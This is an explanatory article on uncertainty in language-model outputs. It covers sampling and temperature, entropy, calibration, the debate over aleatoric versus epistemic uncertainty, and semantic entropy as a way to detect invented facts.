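# Telling harmless variation in wording from lack of knowledge in language-model samples

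## Why a language model answers the same question in different ways

A language model is a program that predicts text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. Someone who asks such an assistant the same question several times will usually get different answers. Often only the phrasing differs, as when the capital of France is "Paris" in one answer and "It's Paris" in the next. Sometimes the question has more than one right answer, such as a request for a novel by Virginia Woolf. Sometimes the model lacks the fact and produces a new guess each time. A reader cannot tell from the variation alone which of these has happened, and the wording is little help because models tend to state guesses as fluently and confidently as facts.

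### How a model produces an answer

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy breaks into 27 tokens, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia). The model bases each prediction on the prefix, which consists of the prompt and any output it has already written. For each prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution.

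The textbook's running example uses the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text by sampling, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose it draws "all". It appends "all" to the prefix and runs the model again, which now gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The software repeats these steps until it draws a special token that ends the text. Each draw changes the prefix for all later draws, so two runs that differ at a single token may then produce quite different paragraphs.

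A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The model first computes a raw score *u* for each token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, temperature, written τ, divides the scores before that step:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, the software ends up choosing the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Values above 1 flatten the distribution.

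Greedy decoding often gives different texts from run to run on real servers, although it should give the same text every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They differed because computers round when they add numbers, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. That order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. Keeping the order constant made all 1,000 texts identical.

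The 1,000 samples, which included 80 distinct texts, were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the sentence gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 samples continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true, and the samples first differed only in how precisely they named a place. Someone who counted each distinct text as a different answer might suspect that the model was very confused.

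### The probability of an answer, and entropy

Because each token has a probability given its prefix, a whole answer has one too: the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the answer and x for the prompt,

p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the example above, the chance of drawing "all" and then "the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Such products shrink quickly as more tokens are added. In the textbook's 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin use a very simple model built from restaurant queries to calculate a probability of 0.000031 for "I want English food", an ordinary sentence. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.35. A low probability for one exact string is therefore normal and does not by itself show that anything in the string is wrong.

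It is more useful to ask how spread out a distribution is. Entropy measures this:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives the sum in nats, and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For the four words after "So long and thanks for", the terms are 0.36, 0.37, 0.28 and 0.20, which add up to 1.21 nats. Four equally likely words would give ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

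The table shows how temperature changes the probabilities of the same four words and the resulting entropy. The probabilities come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the entropies follow from the formula.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
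| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 |

The raw scores are the same in every row, and so is whatever the model has learned. Changing only a setting raised the entropy from 0.20 to 1.38. Entropy measures how much spread there is, but it can't show where the spread comes from.

The same holds for whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these answers had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy over strings would be 1.03 nats, close to the 1.10 nats of three equally likely answers, even though the model puts all its probability on Paris. One remedy is to group the answers by meaning before computing the entropy. The result is called semantic entropy.

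### Two reasons for a probability of 5%

Harmless variation in wording is hard to tell from lack of knowledge even at a single token. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues at Harvard (2024) illustrate this with two sentences about lakes in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*.

In the first case, a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland", and the probability on "Finland" is 5%. Vänern is in Sweden. The other 95% may have been mostly on "Sweden", and sampling happened to pick an unlikely word, or it may have been spread over several European countries. Either way, only one word was right, the model gave "Finland" little probability, and a reader who could see the 5% would have good reason to check.

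In the second example, a model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", giving "lakes" a probability of 5%. This low probability is no reason to suspect that the model lacks knowledge. The other 95% may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and "people", and Sweden can have both beautiful cities and beautiful lakes.

So the same 5% probability reflects ignorance in one sentence and free choice in the other. Entropy can't distinguish the two cases either, because it depends only on the probabilities. If "landscapes", "cities" and "people" were replaced with "Norway", "Estonia" and "Denmark" at the same probabilities, the entropy would not change.

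The two cases are usually called epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, so more knowledge would remove it. For example, a model that had learned more about Vänern would put its probability on "Sweden". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the text. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes it as variability that "no amount of further training could remove". Even a model that knew everything about Sweden might be unable to predict which of its attractions a writer would praise.

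The topic of a sentence does not determine whether a model's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues compare the prefix "Vänern is the largest lake in" with the shorter "Vänern is". The first has one correct continuation, but the second has so many that a model with perfect knowledge of the lake would still spread its probability among them. Both kinds of uncertainty can also occur at the same token, when a model is unsure of a fact and the sentence could also be worded in several ways.

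*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls this two-way division too crude for language models, but grants that it may be a useful foundation. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) says the distinction is not always clear and is irrelevant for many practical applications.

The complaint about clarity is fair, because "aleatoric" covers both a free choice of words and a question with several right answers, and a user may care only about the second. *The Origins of Stochasticity* also treats the ambiguity of human language as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas *A Formal Framework* lists unclear goals in a prompt under epistemic, so a vague question could count as either. The charge of irrelevance is harder to accept, because several common uses of figures for total spread go wrong without the distinction, though it may not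 matter to someone who wants only the total.

### Why good calibration does not settle the matter

A model may have this problem even if its probabilities are reliable. The standard test of reliability is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn only to predict text. Ahdritz and colleagues report that when such a model gives answer A a 30% probability, A is correct about 30% of the time.

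A calibrated forecaster can still be quite ignorant. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows this with coins. One forecaster knows that a coin is fair and gives heads 50%. Another has two coins with opposite biases, say one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and also gives heads 50% because they cannot tell the coins apart. If each coin is tossed 500 times, there will be about 450 heads from the first and 50 from the second, or 500 in 1,000 tosses. The second forecaster's 50% therefore matches the overall frequency of heads, although it is 40 percentage points away from the tossed coin's probability of heads every time.

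Both forecasters pass the test because calibration concerns averages over cases that the forecaster treats alike. Johnson and colleagues put it this way, with p for the true probabilities, p̂ for the model's, and [x] for the group of inputs that the model does not distinguish from x:

p̂(y | x) = E[ p(y | X) | X in [x] ]

The condition requires the model's probability for an answer y to equal the true probability averaged over the group, but the members of the group need not be alike. The average equals the true probability for the fair coin, but not for either coin in the biased pair.

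The two lake sentences fit the same pattern. Among all the tokens to which a calibrated model gives a 5% probability, about one in twenty is the actual next token. "Finland" and "lakes" can both be among these 5% tokens, and calibration alone doesn't show which of the two probabilities reflects a gap in knowledge.

Calibrating whole answers instead of tokens is valuable, but it does not solve this problem, because calibration is still an average over questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are often well calibrated about the meaning of their short answers, so across questions where 70% of the samples agree on an answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time.

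More training data of the usual kind does not help much either, because it normally pairs each input with only one response, which is like seeing each coin tossed once. Johnson and colleagues note that it is in general impossible to tell from such pairs how close a model is to the true distribution without making assumptions about that distribution. In their example, a model is asked to talk about digit 5641 of π. It may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it does not know the digit, or because a speaker who knows the digit might equally have said "Sure, it's an odd number".

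### Who needs the distinction

The distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty is most directly useful for catching invented facts. Highlighting every low-probability token for the reader, which Ahdritz and colleagues call a band-aid, would flag "Finland", but also "lakes" and every other word where several wordings would do, and readers would soon learn to ignore it. A detector that responded only to epistemic uncertainty could mark the few words worth checking, or make the software go back and sample again. Even a perfect detector would miss some errors, because a model may assign high probability to a falsehood that its training data repeated often enough, leaving no uncertainty of either kind to detect.

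A second use is deciding when a model should decline to answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes systems that abstain on uncertain inputs, ask the user for more information, or pass the question to a larger model. If such a system acts on total uncertainty, it will decline to name a Swedish lake because it can give many correct answers. The system should look up a missing fact or admit ignorance, but when a question has several good answers, it should give one of them, or perhaps a list.

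For some uses, people want varied answers. Methods that compare several samples generally treat disagreement as a sign of a poor answer. Yang and colleagues object that a model with only one response to "Tell me a joke" would be useless for much of what people want from it. Training a model to reduce every kind of variation might result in fewer invented facts, but it would probably also make the prose duller.

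According to the same survey, researchers have mostly tested their methods on trivia, such as who won Super Bowl XX, and have often assumed that each question has a single right answer. On such questions, samples that differ in meaning nearly always indicate that the model doesn't know the answer. A method can therefore score well by treating every such difference as a sign of ignorance, even if it can't tell a gap in knowledge from a question with several right answers.

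## Deciding which differences between answers matter

Measuring harmless variation requires first deciding which differences between answers are harmless. The samples alone are not enough to decide this, because a difference that one user would ignore may be what another user asked about.

### Five kinds of difference

Two answers to the same prompt may be worded differently, include different true details, give different correct responses where several exist, or rest on different interpretations of an unclear question. They may also differ because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

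| Kind of difference | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording variation | Asked when Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* came out, a model answers "1925" and then "It came out in 1925" | Ignore it |
| Choice of what to mention | One answer adds that Woolf's own press published the novel, another that *The Great Gatsby* came out the same year | Ignore it, unless the user needs one of these facts |
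| Answer multiplicity | Asked to name a Woolf novel, the model answers *Mrs Dalloway* and then *To the Lighthouse* | Give either, or a list |
| Unclear question | Asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, the model gives the release date for one country and then for another | Ask which country, or state the assumption |
| Missing knowledge | Asked when *Mrs Dalloway* came out, the model answers "1925" and then "1927" | Look it up, or admit doubt |

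The film question comes from *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on how chatbots should handle uncertainty. It cites earlier work that found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. A detector that attributed all the resulting variation to missing knowledge would often be wrong.

The label "aleatoric" does not distinguish between several of these kinds. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), for example, applies it both to unclear questions and to equally correct phrasings. But a system should often ask the user to clarify an unclear question, while it need not ask whether they prefer "1925" or "in 1925".

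Differences in which facts the samples mention can inflate measured uncertainty. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a model that is certain of an answer and knows many facts that each support it. If every sample cites different facts, few samples will imply one another, so a method that groups answers by their full meaning will report about as much uncertainty as if the model did not know the answer.

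Some differences are borderline. "Killed" and "murdered" are near-synonyms, and either may do in a plot summary, but in a news report "murdered" adds the allegation of a crime. A model that dates *Mrs Dalloway* to "the mid-1920s" is correct, but the date may be approximate either because the user seemed to want only a rough idea or because the model lacks knowledge of the exact year. Asking again, this time for the exact year, would help to distinguish these explanations.

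Variation in style is harmless only if the user did not ask for a particular style. Suppose someone requests a sestina about the sea, and the model does not know that a sestina repeats six end-words in a fixed order. Its samples will all be poems about the sea with different line patterns. Grouping them by meaning would put them all in one group and suggest that the model is certain, although it does not know the pattern a sestina requires.

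### Comparing the model with a reference distribution

One way to put numbers on the difference between free choice and ignorance is to compare the model's distribution p with a reference distribution p*, the distribution of answers against which someone judges the model. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over answers drawn from p*. It is large when the model gives little probability to the answers that p* favours. Adding and subtracting Σ p* ln p* splits it into two parts:

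−Σ p* ln p = −Σ p* ln p* + Σ p* ln(p* / p)

cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the reference distribution. No model can do better than this on average, so it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the model matches the reference exactly, and it represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a model gives *Mrs Dalloway* and *To the Lighthouse* a probability of 0.5 each. If the question asked which of them came out in 1925, the target distribution p* gives *Mrs Dalloway* a probability of 1, so its entropy H(p*) is 0 and the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the question asked for either title and p* gives each a probability of 0.5, H(p*) is 0.69 nats and the KL divergence is 0. The model's probabilities and the cross-entropy of 0.69 nats are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart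 requires knowing p*.

p* is easy to choose for the question about 1925, but less so for the request to name a novel. Suppose that 80% of people would name *Mrs Dalloway* and that p* matches those frequencies. H(p*) is then 0.50, and the model with even odds has a KL divergence of 0.19. This divergence counts as epistemic uncertainty, although both the model's answers are right and it lacks only knowledge of what people usually say. A model that always answered *Mrs Dalloway* would have an infinite KL divergence, because it gives no probability to an answer that people sometimes give.

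Someone who cares only about truth can avoid this by treating all the right answers as a single outcome. Both models then have a KL divergence of zero. But the measure no longer reflects whether a model gives varied answers, which may matter to someone who wants ten ideas for a story.

If the reference distribution p* is over exact strings taken from human writing, it includes human habits of phrasing. Wang and Holmes note that training a model to follow instructions may make it wordier than the reference text, so that it fails a string-by-string comparison even if it gets every fact right.

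### Comparing several plausible models

Another decomposition needs no reference distribution, but it needs a set of plausible models. In Bayesian statistics, a learner keeps every setting of the model's parameters, written θ, that might explain the training data, and weights each by its plausibility. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard result for the average of their predictions:

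H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

H(mean prediction) = expected entropy + mutual information

E_θ stands for the weighted average over the models. The expected entropy is the average uncertainty within the individual models, and researchers class it as aleatoric. The mutual information is how much learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the answer. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction, and researchers class it as epistemic.

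The table applies this to the question of which of the two Woolf novels came out in 1925. It assumes two equally plausible models.

| Probability of *Mrs Dalloway* in the two models | Entropy of the mean prediction | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The mean prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total is the same. The row with 0.9 and 0.1 matches the forecaster who has two biased coins and cannot tell them apart.

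*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) derives the mutual-information decomposition from a general form of the comparison with p*. It uses each plausible model in turn as the reference distribution, substitutes the mean prediction for p, and averages the results. Because the learner's own candidate models replace the unknown truth, the method fails if they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose every model gives *To the Lighthouse* a probability of 0.99 and *Mrs Dalloway* the remaining 0.01. The total entropy is then only 0.06 nats and the mutual information is zero, but the KL divergence against a p* that puts all its probability on *Mrs Dalloway* is 4.61 nats.

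A chatbot normally runs on one fixed model, which makes the decomposition useless unless someone supplies more models. With only one model in the set, the mean prediction is that model's own prediction, so the expected entropy equals the total and the mutual information is zero. Lin and colleagues point out that the calculation then classifies all of the model's doubt as aleatoric, even when the doubt reflects missing knowledge. It would assign 0.69 nats of supposedly irreducible uncertainty to a model with even odds on the 1925 question, although a library catalogue could settle the answer. Vashurin and colleagues say that the zero arises because a single model cannot express epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the model has none.

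Building a suitable set of models is difficult. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, there is no tractable way to estimate the mutual information for models as large as language models, so researchers use substitutes. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) trained five small add-ons to the same model, each from a different random start, and measured how much the five versions disagreed on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They tested whether this disagreement predicted errors using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.499 for one model and 0.498 for another. The five versions shared a base model and training questions, so they probably also shared most of the base model's gaps in knowledge.

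### Letting the user's needs decide

Either decomposition requires someone to say which answers count as the same outcome. Wang and Holmes make this depend on the user. They start from a similarity measure S(y′, y), which expresses how well a response y′ would serve the user if y were a correct response. Its negative is a loss, r(y′, y), which anyone may rescale for convenience. The uncertainty is the smallest expected loss that any available response can achieve, judged by the model's own distribution:

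R = min over y′ of E[ r(y′, y) ], with y drawn from p

Several familiar measures are special cases of R. If answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, R is the variance. If the loss is logarithmic, R is the entropy. If the loss depends only on whether two answers mean the same thing, R measures uncertainty about meaning.

Suppose ten samples date *Mrs Dalloway* to 1925 five times, to 1926 three times and to 1927 twice. An acceptable answer has a loss of 0, and any other answer has a loss of 1. For a librarian who needs the exact year, the best response is 1925, with an expected loss of 0.5. For a reader who accepts any date within one year, the best response is 1926, with an expected loss of 0. The same samples therefore show considerable uncertainty for the librarian and none for the reader.

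The reader accepts 1925 for 1926 and 1926 for 1927, but not 1925 for 1927, so sorting the samples into groups cannot capture the reader's standard. Wang and Holmes's formula can, because it compares answers in pairs. It also works for the sestina, since S can give higher scores to answers with the right form.

Epistemic uncertainty can be measured as how much further information would lower the expected loss. Suppose one plausible model gives 1925 a probability of 1, and another equally plausible model gives 1927 a probability of 1. The librarian's expected loss is 0.5 now and would be 0 after finding out which year is right, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5. For someone who only wants to know the decade, it is 0, because learning the exact year would not improve the answer. With a logarithmic loss, the same calculation gives the mutual information.

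This is the most convincing account of when two answers count as the same, but it is hard to apply. Someone must write down what the user wants in a form that a computer can evaluate with little computation, and many chatbot users have never said what they want. The expected loss also depends on the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will appear too certain. Wang and Holmes accept that simpler methods may work better when a model is badly calibrated.

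### The dispute over "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, makes the same argument in largely the same words, so it adds little independent support.

In their main example, shown in the last row of the table above, a learner has ruled out every model except two, which make opposite predictions with certainty. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement consider it maximal here, and the mutual information is as high as it can be for two outcomes. Those who define it by how many models remain plausible consider it almost zero, because the learner has eliminated nearly all of them. They would put the maximum where every probability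 from 0 to 1 is still equally plausible, but the mutual information there is only 0.19 nats. A third group measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a question lies from the training data, and the example doesn't give enough information to determine that.

People also disagree about what "aleatoric" means. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error no matter how much data is collected. This error counts as aleatoric if the term means uncertainty that the best model of the chosen type cannot remove, but not if the term is defined by the data alone, since fitting a curve would remove the error.

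Whether uncertainty looks aleatoric or epistemic can depend on whether the model can ask a follow-up question. Suppose a user asks about the first Harry Potter film without naming a country. If the model must answer at once, it cannot find out the country, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If it can ask, the uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) accept this consequence in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce, such as a question to the user or a search. Under this definition, even uncertainty about a coin toss is epistemic for someone who can measure the coin's motion precisely. *aleatoric uncertainty is a skill issue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the noise floor a choice of "level of description",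 but grants that the choice is useful in engineering.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires a different source. In its example, the training data contain no information about a hidden yes-or-no fact. The mutual information stays at ln 2 however large the dataset grows, but a single observation of the right kind would reveal the fact. Similarly, when someone asks a language model about an election held after its training text ended, more text from before the election won't help, but one news report will.

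Published work also uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in incompatible ways. Hou and colleagues (2024) generated several clarifications of a question and measured how much the model's answers varied between them. They called this variation aleatoric and the uncertainty that remained after clarification epistemic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to calling the variation aleatoric, because the method is meant to reduce it by asking the user. Vashurin and colleagues object to calling the remaining uncertainty epistemic, because an outcome may be random even when the question is clear. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses "epistemic" for wrong answers that a model states confidently and "aleatoric" for wrong answers in which it admits doubt. Under the usual definitions, however, uncertainty is clearly epistemic when a model says it does not know a fact.

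Experimental evidence also counts against the dichotomy. ICLR reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared twelve methods for estimating both noise and ignorance, and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. Scores meant to capture noise were about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as scores meant to capture ignorance. The plotted example comes from image classifiers, and the result shows only that these estimators fail to separate the two quantities, which may still be distinct.

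### Sorting by source instead

Some researchers instead look at where the variation comes from. *The Origins of Stochasticity* lists four sources: the input, the model's parameters, the next-token distributions and the decoding procedure that picks tokens from them. These sources are not independent, because earlier ones affect later ones. When the parameters lack the relevant knowledge, the next-token distribution spreads out, and the decoder then draws different answers from it.

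Taparia and colleagues distinguish input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. They vary input ambiguity with five paraphrases of the question, knowledge gaps with the five add-ons, and decoding randomness with repeated sampling. They change one of these at a time and compute the semantic entropy of the answers. On TriviaQA, the entropy from repeated sampling best predicted the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.731. The entropy from paraphrasing worked best for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, with an AUROC of 0.761. All three scores did poorly on school mathematics problems, with AUROCs between 0.334 and 0.598.

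The procedures do not fully measure what these categories are named for. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning of an unclear question is just as unclear, so differences between the answers to paraphrases mainly reflect the model's sensitivity to phrasing. The label "decoding randomness" is also doubtful. When asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons, the Gemma model gave the correct answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding but sometimes gave Ted Cassidy when sampling. Sampling can produce the wrong name only because the model assigns it some probability, which is a sign of incomplete knowledge. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that their three scores overlap and do not add up to a total.

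Vashurin and colleagues still divide total uncertainty into parts that add up to it, but they give unclear questions a separate term. They split the aleatoric part into "specification uncertainty" (the expected reduction from learning what the user meant) and the uncertainty that remains once that is known. They had a language model write five possible clarifications of each question. In one test, they used an ensemble of small Gemma models to try to pick out the ambiguous questions in a set of 1,971. Specification uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the remaining aleatoric term and 0.54 for the epistemic term. Total entropy without any clarifications was at chance, 0.50.

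Their method was less successful at isolating missing knowledge. On the 830 unambiguous questions from the same set, the remaining aleatoric term predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with only 0.68 for the epistemic term. Mistakes on clear trivia questions should mostly reflect what the models do not know, so the epistemic term should predict them better if the names are taken literally. It likely did not because, as with a single model, the calculation counts each model's own doubt as aleatoric, whatever caused it.

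### The case for keeping the two terms

The critics would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the terms roughly convey a method's purpose and remain useful during training, especially for choosing which data to collect next. They ask only that authors define the terms each time. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) attribute the confusion to using two words for more than two quantities, which is also an argument for adding terms.

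Sale and colleagues defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a 2026 paper whose title calls it "Meaningful and Indispensable". According to Vashurin and colleagues, Sale's group holds that the distinction depends on the information available in a given setting, such as whether the user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), reducibility likewise depends on what one defines as knowledge. This reading makes most of the contradictions less serious. For example, the Harry Potter question is aleatoric for a system that must answer from the prompt alone and epistemic for one that can ask, so the two labels don't conflict.

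The distinction is also still useful in practice, because no amount of extra knowledge will reveal which country the user had in mind, and a clarifying question won't teach the model when *Mrs Dalloway* came out. But the critics have shown that neither word means much until someone has specified the question, the standard of comparison and the available remedies.

### What to write down before sampling

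- What the user will do with the answer, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.
- Which differences in wording, precision, style and optional detail leave the answer the same. A few borderline examples, decided in advance, are more useful than a general rule.
- Whether the question has one intended reading, and whether the system may ask about it.
- What serves as the reference distribution: the answers people would actually give, equal weight for every right answer, or one outcome that covers all of them.
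- If the method compares several models, how they were made and what training data they share.
- Which actions are available, such as asking, looking something up, giving a list or declining to answer. Two kinds of variation that lead to the same action do not need separate scores.

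## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Once we have decided which differences between answers matter, we can use semantic entropy to apply that decision to a batch of samples. It sorts the samples into clusters by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the clusters. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, which needs only one model and no extra training.

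### The procedure

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "*Mrs Dalloway* came out in May 1925" entails "*Mrs Dalloway* came out in 1925", but not vice versa, so these answers count as different.

The entailment test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

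The full procedure for a question x is:

1. Sample M answers from the model, usually about ten, and record the probability p(s | x) of each string s.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare each further answer with the first member of every existing cluster, using a classifier that tests for entailment in both directions. If both tests succeed, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
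4. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each cluster c: p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x).
5. Divide these sums by their total, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy: SE = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x).

For step 3, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Ten answers that all mean the same thing require nine comparisons, and ten that all differ require 45. Checking only one member per cluster assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold because the classifier can make mistakes, so the clusters may depend on the order of the answers. They saw no noticeable problem in practice.

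Step 5 uses the revised formula from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The formula in the 2023 paper instead averages −ln p(c | x) with equal weight on every cluster. Two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would then score 1.20 nats, although their entropy is 0.33. A blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that the new formula gave much better results.

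The *Nature* version also corrects for the low probabilities of long strings by replacing each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at every token then scores 0.9 instead of 0.35. Two such answers in one cluster add up to 1.8, so step 5 has to divide by the total. Farquhar and colleagues say the adjustment has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

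When a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, a simpler version called discrete semantic entropy can estimate p(c | x) as the share of the M answers that fall in cluster c. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a study of when to pass a question to another model, divides the entropy by ln M so that it ranges from 0 to 1 for every M. The score for a given split still depends on M, so a 90–10 split scores 0.14 with ten samples and 0.07 with a hundred.

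### Splitting entropy into meaning and wording

In Kuhn and colleagues' main example, a model answers the question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one cluster with a combined probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33 nats. If the second string were "Rome", no answers would merge and both entropies would be 0.94 nats.

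The difference of 0.62 nats is the entropy of the wording. Each string a belongs to exactly one cluster c, so its probability is that of the cluster times that of the string within the cluster: p(a) = p(c) × p(a | c). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the strings gives

−Σ p(a) ln p(a) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) − Σ p(c) Σ p(a | c) ln p(a | c)

H(answer) = H(meaning) + H(answer given meaning)

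Within the Paris cluster, the two strings have probabilities of 5/9 and 4/9, which give an entropy of 0.69 nats. The cluster has a probability of 0.9, so it contributes 0.62 nats. The London cluster contains only one string, so it contributes nothing.

The identity is exact for the model's true probabilities over all strings, but only approximate when computed from length-adjusted scores or a few samples. It also takes the clusters as given. Merging two clusters moves entropy from the first term to the second, so if a classifier treats "killed" and "murdered" as equivalent, the difference counts as wording even in a news report, where it matters.

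Semantic entropy removes variation in wording but leaves in other harmless variation, so the meaning term is not yet a measure of ignorance. In the example, all 0.33 nats come from the chance of a wrong answer, but a request for any Woolf novel would give the same figure if the model split its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two correct titles. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

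### How well it predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 30 billion parameters from the 2022 OPT family. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a paragraph containing the answer. They counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer.

For the largest model, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Length-adjusted entropy over strings reached 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping by meaning helped only a little. Counting the clusters gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA. Ten samples formed 3.89 clusters on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

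Because the method depends on the entailment classifier, Kuhn and colleagues also checked the classifier by hand. They labelled 300 samples from each dataset and found that it correctly judged whether answers had the same meaning in 92.7% of samples on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (an appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA). At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words, and accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 decisions.

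These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and according to OATML, subtle bugs in the code made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

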